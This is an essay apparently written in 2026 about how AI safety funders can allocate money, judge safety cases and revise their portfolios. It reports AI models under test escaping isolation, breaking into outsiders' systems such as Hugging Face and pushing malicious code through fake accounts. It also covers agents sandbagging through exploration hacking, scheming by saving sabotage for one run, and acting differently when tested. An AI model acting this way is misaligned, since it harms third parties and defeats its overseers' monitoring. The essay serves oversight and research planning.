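DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge with the US government's AI standards centre. The programme funds university-led research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance through one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The short awards would let managers redirect money quickly. But the four research areas are mostly methods, so a manager would still have to choose a threat and a measurable goal to make the programme a mission.

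#### Prizes

SFF offers a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, in which staff from one company help check another under independent supervision. The inspections would look for security problems before a model's release, such as ways for the model to escape its test environment. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, has promised at least $5 million and will add as much as $5 million more if others contribute. A prize makes sense here because an inspection either happens or doesn't, and SFF can't know which company or outside group can arrange one.

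Whether anyone enters depends on a simple comparison:

expected gain from entering = (chance of winning × prize) − cost of the attempt

If an inspection costs $2 million to arrange and has a 30% chance of qualifying for a prize, the organizer would lose an average of $0.5 million with a $5 million prize and gain an average of $1 million with a $10 million prize. Even with the larger prize, a small nonprofit may be unable to risk $2 million. SFF has partly addressed this problem by considering grants for planned inspections and offering to check eligibility in advance.

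Prizes are less suitable for exploratory theory, because nobody can say beforehand what a winning result would look like. Paying for good work afterwards, as the Corrigibility Research Fund does, avoids this problem but doesn't help a researcher who can't afford to begin.

#### New organisations

A new organisation is worth its cost when small projects can't reach a critical mass, or when someone has to maintain the result for years. A secure place to test dangerous models is a likely example. Starting an organisation to fill an empty cell is riskier if the problem is too hard for now, because the staff will then need other work. Tailwind's stages reduce this risk if Coefficient is willing to stop funding a project after the first stage.

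### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient provided about 72% of the 2025 total in the table and should provide about 54% in 2026. The field depends on Moskovitz's money even more than these shares suggest, because he is also paying $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round and has contributed to Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient cut its spending by 30%, the loss would be $300 million, more than any other funder in the table expects to give.

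A field with one main funder also depends mainly on that funder's judgement. If three funders each wrongly reject 30% of good proposals, and their mistakes are independent, only 2.7% of good proposals will be rejected by all three. But a project too large for the other funders gets only one chance. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as calling the Resolution grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is two and a half times the size of SFF's entire main round.

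Coefficient is looking for other donors and expanding the team that advises them. Resolution says Coefficient will be its only funder at first, but it hopes to raise money from several sources once it has shown some success. These steps make the loss of one donor less dangerous, but they do less to correct Coefficient's mistakes if new donors follow its advice.

Astralis has spread its funding sources more widely, with more than a dozen donors in several countries and none dominant. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* describes a system in which donors share the cost of projects, can choose which evaluators to defer to, and keep control of their money. They commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. This makes donors easier to attract, but a research group can't plan several years of work around money nobody has promised.

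When several evaluators share the decisions, the final division of money is harder to predict. SFF's evaluators recommended $31 million for Freedom, one of its three tracks, after SFF had estimated $2–4 million. The evaluators may have found better projects than SFF expected. Still, a funder that uses this process should compare the recommended grants with its method-threat table before paying them, because no single evaluator is responsible for the whole portfolio.

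### Wealth tied to AI companies

Berger expects the new wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, more than 20 times the AI safety total for 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that this figure is a model projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. The figure covers giving to every cause, so AI safety might receive only a small part of it.

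Anthropic went public in November 2026, but how much its shareholders can give still depends on the share price. If the price fell by 30% before a donor sold any shares, those shares would pay for 30% less research.

A much larger fall is possible. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen collected comments from about five people familiar with the subject. One thought the chance was "not that low" and, if anything, would have guessed higher than the 10% they said Claude had given. These are quick guesses without a forecasting record behind them.

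Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a large share of their wealth in AI, in addition to the obvious exposure of AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Their actual holdings aren't public in enough detail to check. The effect on a donor is easy to calculate:

share of wealth left = 1 − (share held in AI companies × fall in their value)

A donor with 70% of their wealth in AI companies would be left with 44% of their total wealth if those companies lost 80% of their value. Ten such donors would provide little protection against a loss of funding, because the same fall would lead them all to cut their grants at once.

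One person Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth far less if AI had stalled. This is a good point for threats that require much more capable models, but after a crash criminals could still misuse the models they can already download. Chen also notes that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival, in which case Anthropic's shareholders would lose their money while AI continued to advance.

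Funders can protect their grants against a fall in AI share prices by selling some shares early, or by paying a multi-year grant in full at the start. Paying in full leaves them less power to stop a failing project. A reasonable compromise is to put the money in cash or government bonds when the grant begins and release it in stages, so that later payments depend on the grantee's results rather than the price of AI shares.

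### Conflicts of interest

Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies may be reluctant to fund work that would hurt those companies. Stan cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Redwood Research, one of the two outside investigators OpenAI brought in, depends heavily on money from Coefficient. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny.

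No one has shown that a donor's shares changed a particular grant. The main concern is that researchers may never propose some projects, for instance because they assume that an Anthropic shareholder won't pay for a critical study of Anthropic. A funder's records don't show proposals that were never made.

Coefficient sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, will keep the shares. They will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund says the purpose is to keep Coefficient's AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in companies that policy would affect. The arrangement removes the incentive from those investments but not a donor's wider financial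 exposure to AI.

Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The Alignment Project accepts money from OpenAI, which says its contribution doesn't influence the selection process. That protects the current round, but the project's managers may still want OpenAI to contribute again. Publishing their reasons for rejecting proposals critical of the project's backers would help outsiders judge whether this affects their decisions.

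The larger funding gap is in work that AI companies would dislike and that philanthropists who own AI shares might avoid. Governments are better placed to pay for this work, although they have their own interests in national AI companies. A funder could record its financial interests next to each cell in its method-threat table. If all of a cell's funders share an interest, the next grant should preferably come from a funder without it.

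### Too few grantmakers or too few projects

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. The 2026 total works out to about $31–62 million per grantmaker. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money may take years to reach projects because there are so few people to assess them. If the shortest forecasts of AI progress are right, that money would arrive too late.

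At its 2025 average of about $1.8 million per grant, Coefficient would need about 570 grants to give away $1 billion, compared with the 232 it made in 2025. It could instead make larger grants, and it seems to be doing so. The average grant recorded by its AI fund rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, even without the Resolution grant, though later additions to the database could change this. Larger grants save assessors' time but make it more likely that small, neglected cells stay empty.

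Before the new money arrived, critics had complained that Open Philanthropy supported too little technical research. Favaloro, who made technical grants there, agreed that it had too few grantmaking staff, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire, and that this had held it back. But when the organisation looked for opportunities it had missed, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

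There is also contrary evidence, at least for small projects. A $1 million round on grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, attracted 581 applications. The round funded 33 of the 91 projects that reviewers endorsed. These grants averaged about $30,000, and a reviewer may endorse an experiment of that size without thinking it excellent. There may be plenty of small projects but too few people able to run large ones.

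Many funders now try to create the projects they want. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* rejects the idea that grantmakers mainly sort through proposals and decide the borderline cases. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of a funder's AI governance team sought recruiters who could find founders to fill gaps the team had identified. Both pieces were also meant to attract job applicants, which is a reason to emphasise how much a grantmaker can achieve. But finding founders addresses a shortage that better sorting of proposals can't, and medical research shows how expensive it can be to draw people to a topic far from their own with money alone.

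Funders can also let more people make decisions. About 40 people at SFF each have $400,000–500,000 for fast grants, and BlueDot Impact takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026), an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, worries that the field is returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022. That year, the FTX Future Fund gave many people budgets to award as they saw fit, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Young sets aside the fraud at FTX and asks which grants and decisions were mistakes. Young also wants a better way to report problems in the community, and Chen suggests a kind of court to settle allegations.

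Funders can most safely move quickly on small projects that can do little harm if they fail. A $20,000 test of whether a probe detects hidden goals needs little more than a check that the researcher is competent and that the result would change someone's decision. A $20 million organisation deserves slower review, because it can draw scarce researchers away from better work. A funder short of staff could delegate small grants within cells it has already chosen and contribute to a fund that has vetted more good proposals than it can afford. Its own grantmakers could then focus on large grants and on the cells where nobody is applying.

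## Checking the portfolio against real systems and revising it

A grant can produce good papers, working software and well-trained researchers without making any AI system safer. To check whether its grants have improved safety, a funder can choose a system that exists or soon will, work out what argument would justify trusting it, and see which parts of that argument the grants have strengthened. Writing the argument as a safety case makes the missing parts easy to see.

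### Reading a safety case from the top down

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is often a tree with the main claim at the top, such as "this agent will not sabotage our research". That claim is split into smaller claims, with an argument for why they would be enough to establish it. The splitting continues until every claim at the bottom rests on evidence, such as a test result or a mathematical proof. The tree can also include "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. For example, if the evidence that a model is honest comes from tests, one defeater is that the model recognises when it is being tested.

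A safety case can reveal a need that no existing method meets, because it starts with the conclusion and works down through a tree of claims to what we would need to know, whereas a method-threat table starts with the methods researchers already have. If a claim at the bottom of the tree has no evidence, research on it is a candidate for a grant. If a project's results would not appear anywhere in the tree, the funder should ask what else justifies it.

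### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and is slightly better than people at AI research. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for about 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The sketch focuses on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

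The developers train the agent through a form of debate. One copy breaks an answer into smaller claims, and another copy estimates how likely each is to be true. The scoring should make honesty the best strategy for both copies. The safety case rests on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate nearly as well as it can | A proof that good debaters can exist with realistic computing power; signs that more training brings little improvement; evidence that the agent is not holding back | Nobody knows how to get robust evidence that it is not holding back |
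| An agent that debates this well is nearly always correct | A proof that a short debate gives the same result as examining every argument; trials of how well people judge | People may make systematic errors, and small errors in the estimates may change the result |
| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use | Continued training during use, with a check that developers have set it up correctly | This works only where a few mistakes do little damage |
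| The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a calculation that the agent cannot take that many | The agent might need fewer bad actions as it improves, or might coordinate across runs |

The calculation for the last claim begins with a simple product:

expected bad actions = error rate × number of actions

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and sabotage would need at least 30 bad ones. With an error rate of 1%, the developers should expect 10 bad actions. If errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in a million, but at an error rate of 3% it would be slightly more than half. A scheming agent's errors wouldn't be independent, because it could behave perfectly in most runs and save its 30 bad actions for one of them. The sketch therefore has further protections, including a checking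 model that debates the finished paper several times and rejects the paper if it fails any of the debates.

The argument works only if all four claims are true, unlike defence in depth, where one working layer is enough. If three of the claims each had a 90% chance of being true and the fourth had a 30% chance, and they were independent, the argument would have a 22% chance of holding. Raising one of the 90% claims to 99% would increase that only to 24%, while raising the 30% claim to 60% would double it to 44%. A funder should therefore look first at the weakest claim, provided research has some chance of strengthening it.

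#### The research problems it turned up

An agent might avoid a good strategy during training because it doesn't want training to reinforce that strategy. For example, it might never use a counterargument that it would prefer people not to know about. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and consider it a major gap. They strongly expect that ruling it out will need new techniques for examining a model's internals. Debate belongs in the scalable oversight row of the table, but the claim that the agent isn't holding back depends on the interpretability row, so funding only better debate rules would leave that claim unsupported.

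They also called for better debate rules and more experiments. In earlier experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage. Most of these experiments used a single dataset and simple debates. The other two problems are extending the argument to situations where a few errors could be disastrous, and finding out how far honest answers lead to safe actions.

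Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. It was still useful as the basis for the alignment section of the institute's research agenda. A funder can do the same for one threat by writing the safety case it would like to see and then looking for the claims that nobody can yet support.

Developers usually write safety cases late in a system's development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for focusing on justifying a finished system. In established safety engineering, engineers use the case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

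A tidy tree can also make researchers seem to know more than they do. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence, as scientists do, instead of checking a company's claims one by one. This is a good reason to treat the branches of a safety case as provisional and to fund some investigations that don't start from the company's argument.

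### What Anthropic's low risk rating depends on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real argument of this kind. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that misalignment limited to particular situations should do little harm. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe if a model were misaligned in a known way or only in some situations. If misalignment affected everything a model does and went unnoticed, Anthropic considers prevention only "somewhat likely".

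Anthropic concludes that the risk is low, which is a less favourable rating than before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk from the previous summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic says it could be wrong if models have more hidden ability or recognise tests more often than it believes, or if they change suddenly as they grow.

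In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

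If METR is right, most of the confidence that misalignment risk is low today comes from capability evaluations, and many of the other filled cells in the misalignment column are not what keeps it low. Training, interpretability and monitoring may all help, but nobody has shown that they would be enough against a more capable model. A capability evaluation can only show that a model is not yet able to do the harm, so this protection can disappear as models improve, even if every method works as well as before.

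A simple product shows how quickly that could happen:

chance of catastrophe = chance the model is capable of it × chance it tries × chance the safeguards fail

With invented values of 2%, 30% and 50%, the result is 0.3%. If the chance that the model is capable rose from 2% to 50%, the result would be 7.5%, 25 times as high. To bring it back to 0.3% through safeguards alone, developers would have to cut the safeguards' failure rate from 50% to 2%.

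The evaluations are also becoming less informative. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

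A funder who accepts this picture urgently needs both harder capability tests, which would show how much longer the capability argument will hold, and evidence that alignment training and safeguards would work on a model capable of catastrophe. The evidence will probably take longer to produce than the tests, so the funder shouldn't wait for the capability argument to fail before paying for it.

#### How much weight to give METR's view

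Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The veto still matters, because readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic blocked. For its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

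Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Ties to AI companies would tend to make a reviewer too friendly, so they give more reason to doubt METR's agreement with the low rating than its criticism of the evidence.

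### Threats revealed by the 2026 incidents

During 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took harmful or unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet, and it got into outsiders' systems. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used fake accounts to push a real developer to accept malicious code. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that got around the controls isolating them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

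These incidents don't fit easily into the earlier table. No malicious user was involved, so they weren't misuse. The entries under misalignment mostly concern models that deceive their overseers or that developers have already released. Here the testing itself harmed people outside the company. Developers run these tests with safeguards off or reduced to see a model's full abilities. The evaluations row therefore needs to list harm as well as benefit, and the threat list needs something like "a model under test harms people outside the company".

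The next task is to list the steps: testers reduce the safeguards, the model can reach real systems, it takes a harmful action to finish its task, and nobody notices in time. Better isolation would prevent the second step, training could prevent the third, and monitoring could prevent the fourth.

The cause partly determines which step should be funded next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the problem to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Isolation would be enough if the faulty set-up were the only cause. But when the UK institute replayed its own scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. A belief that the target was imaginary therefore can't fully explain the model's behaviour,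 at least in that case.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the lower rate reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested. In March, METR (2026) raised the same doubt about an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. Until someone separates the two explanations, a funder shouldn't count the lower rate as evidence that the training works.

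The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and identified three. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious. A quarter with no known incidents may therefore only reflect gaps in the search.

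Past incidents make good tests of new safeguards. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and the ones it missed were of low severity. OpenAI already knew about these cases when it built the system, so a funder testing a similar tool should hold back some incidents from its designers.

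### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

In August, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run because an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or power stations.

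By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These measures partly answer the complaint that developers write safety cases only for finished systems.

The reviews also give researchers a date to work towards. Someone building a tool to detect hidden goals could ask which claim in the next review it would support, and how accurate the reviewers would want it to be. Researchers outside OpenAI can do this only if the company publishes enough of each case to show where evidence is missing.

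Safety cases also have little effect if a weak one doesn't delay anything. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance of safety. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A funder with the same flexibility could easily keep paying for methods that don't work, so it should decide in advance what would make it stop.

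### A procedure for revising the table

These rules are suggestions based on the cases above, and a funder should expect to adjust them.

#### What to review each quarter

Every three months, a funder could review the cells that its safety case depends on most, those with new results, and those whose evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, because reviewing the whole table that often would take too long. For each cell, the funder would compare the result with the prediction in the project form, name the newest model on which the method has worked, and ask the intended user whether it has changed any decision. The funder could review the whole table, including the threat list and the staff counts, once a year.

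#### Events that should bring a review forward

| Event | What to check | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model does harm that no entry describes | The threat list, then the methods for each step | Attacks on outsiders during tests |
| A model crosses a capability threshold | Every cell that assumes models can't do something | OpenAI's Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks |
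| A test can no longer measure the newest models | Every cell that cites the test | METR's hardest tasks and Mythos 5 |
| A shared failure condition becomes more likely | All the methods it would defeat | Models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down |
| A safeguard turns out not to have been working | Its own cell and any method that relies on it | An eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's filters |

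OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains what the second event means in practice. With the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A monitor that was adequate because models needed human help would need new tests immediately.

An early review should take days and cover only the affected cells. After an incident, the funder may also need an outside investigation. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might require.

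#### Results that should end a line of work

A funder should normally stop paying for a method in a given cell if the work produces the result that the researchers wrote down at the start as evidence against the method. It should also stop if a cheaper method works as well, or if the intended users have seen the method work and still don't plan to use it. In the last case, the funder might first pay for one attempt to remove whatever is stopping them.

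The rule has to state the sample size as well as the threshold. Suppose the funder will stop supporting a weapons probe if testers get past it more than 20% of the time, and they get past it in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%. If the true rate were exactly 20%, a result at least this bad would still happen about one time in five, so the funder should test further. With 200 attempts, a rate of 30% or higher would happen less than one time in a thousand, and the funder could stop with confidence. Before accepting a null result, the funder should confirm that the test can detect the effect in a model where researchers have deliberately created it.

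Theoretical work may not produce a test result for years, so the funder can set a time limit and then check whether it has at least turned a vague problem into a claim that someone could prove or test. The debate sketch would pass, because it replaced "make sure the agent is honest" with four narrower claims.

A method dropped from one cell can still be useful elsewhere. When Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders, it kept using them to suggest hypotheses. ARPA managers' power to stop projects would suit these decisions, but researchers who expect to lose their jobs after a bad result have a reason to hide it. A funder could guarantee six months' pay to researchers who publish the negative result and move to another threat.

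#### Keeping methods in reserve

Some methods aren't worth using now but could become essential. Debate, for example, might become essential if people could no longer judge models' work unaided. A small team has to keep such a method usable by testing it on a current model at least once a year. The funder also needs to write down what would trigger an expansion of the work and estimate how long the expansion would take. If debate needed 18 months to be ready and measurements suggested that human judgement would fail in 12, debate would be ready six months too late. The trigger for expanding work on debate would therefore have to come at least 18 months before the expected need, and earlier if the forecast is uncertain.

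A funder with a $100 million budget might spend $5 million a year keeping two or three reserve methods ready and leave another $5 million uncommitted for needs that early reviews uncover. The right amounts depend on how fast the funder expects AI to advance. The funder should also drop any reserve method that repeatedly fails its yearly test.

### Common failures of revision

Cells in the table tend to stay filled because researchers want to continue their work, grantmakers don't like admitting that a grant failed, and sometimes nobody checks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) that was relevant to chemical and biological risks. During those months, the table would have shown a working safeguard. Evidence should therefore have an expiry date, such as one year or the next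 major model, whichever comes first. If nobody renews the evidence, the cell should change to "unknown" rather than "does not work".

Funders also measure success by papers, because papers are easy to count. Interpretability accounts for more than a third of published safety papers, but METR didn't cite it as the main reason for the low risk from Anthropic's models. Better measures are whether the research produced a tool that a developer adopted, changed a decision, or strengthened or weakened a claim in a safety case. A negative result that led a developer to drop a useless safeguard would count as a success. These measures favour work that is ready for use, so funders need to judge exploratory theory separately.

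The third failure is letting grantees grade their own claims. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and supported this partly with a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, some of it from its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

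A funder can set aside a small part of each large grant for an evaluator who doesn't depend on the grantee for money or permission to publish. The evaluator should be told before the work begins which results would count as disconfirming, and should have access to the raw data. Cotra recommends that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the organisations they assess.
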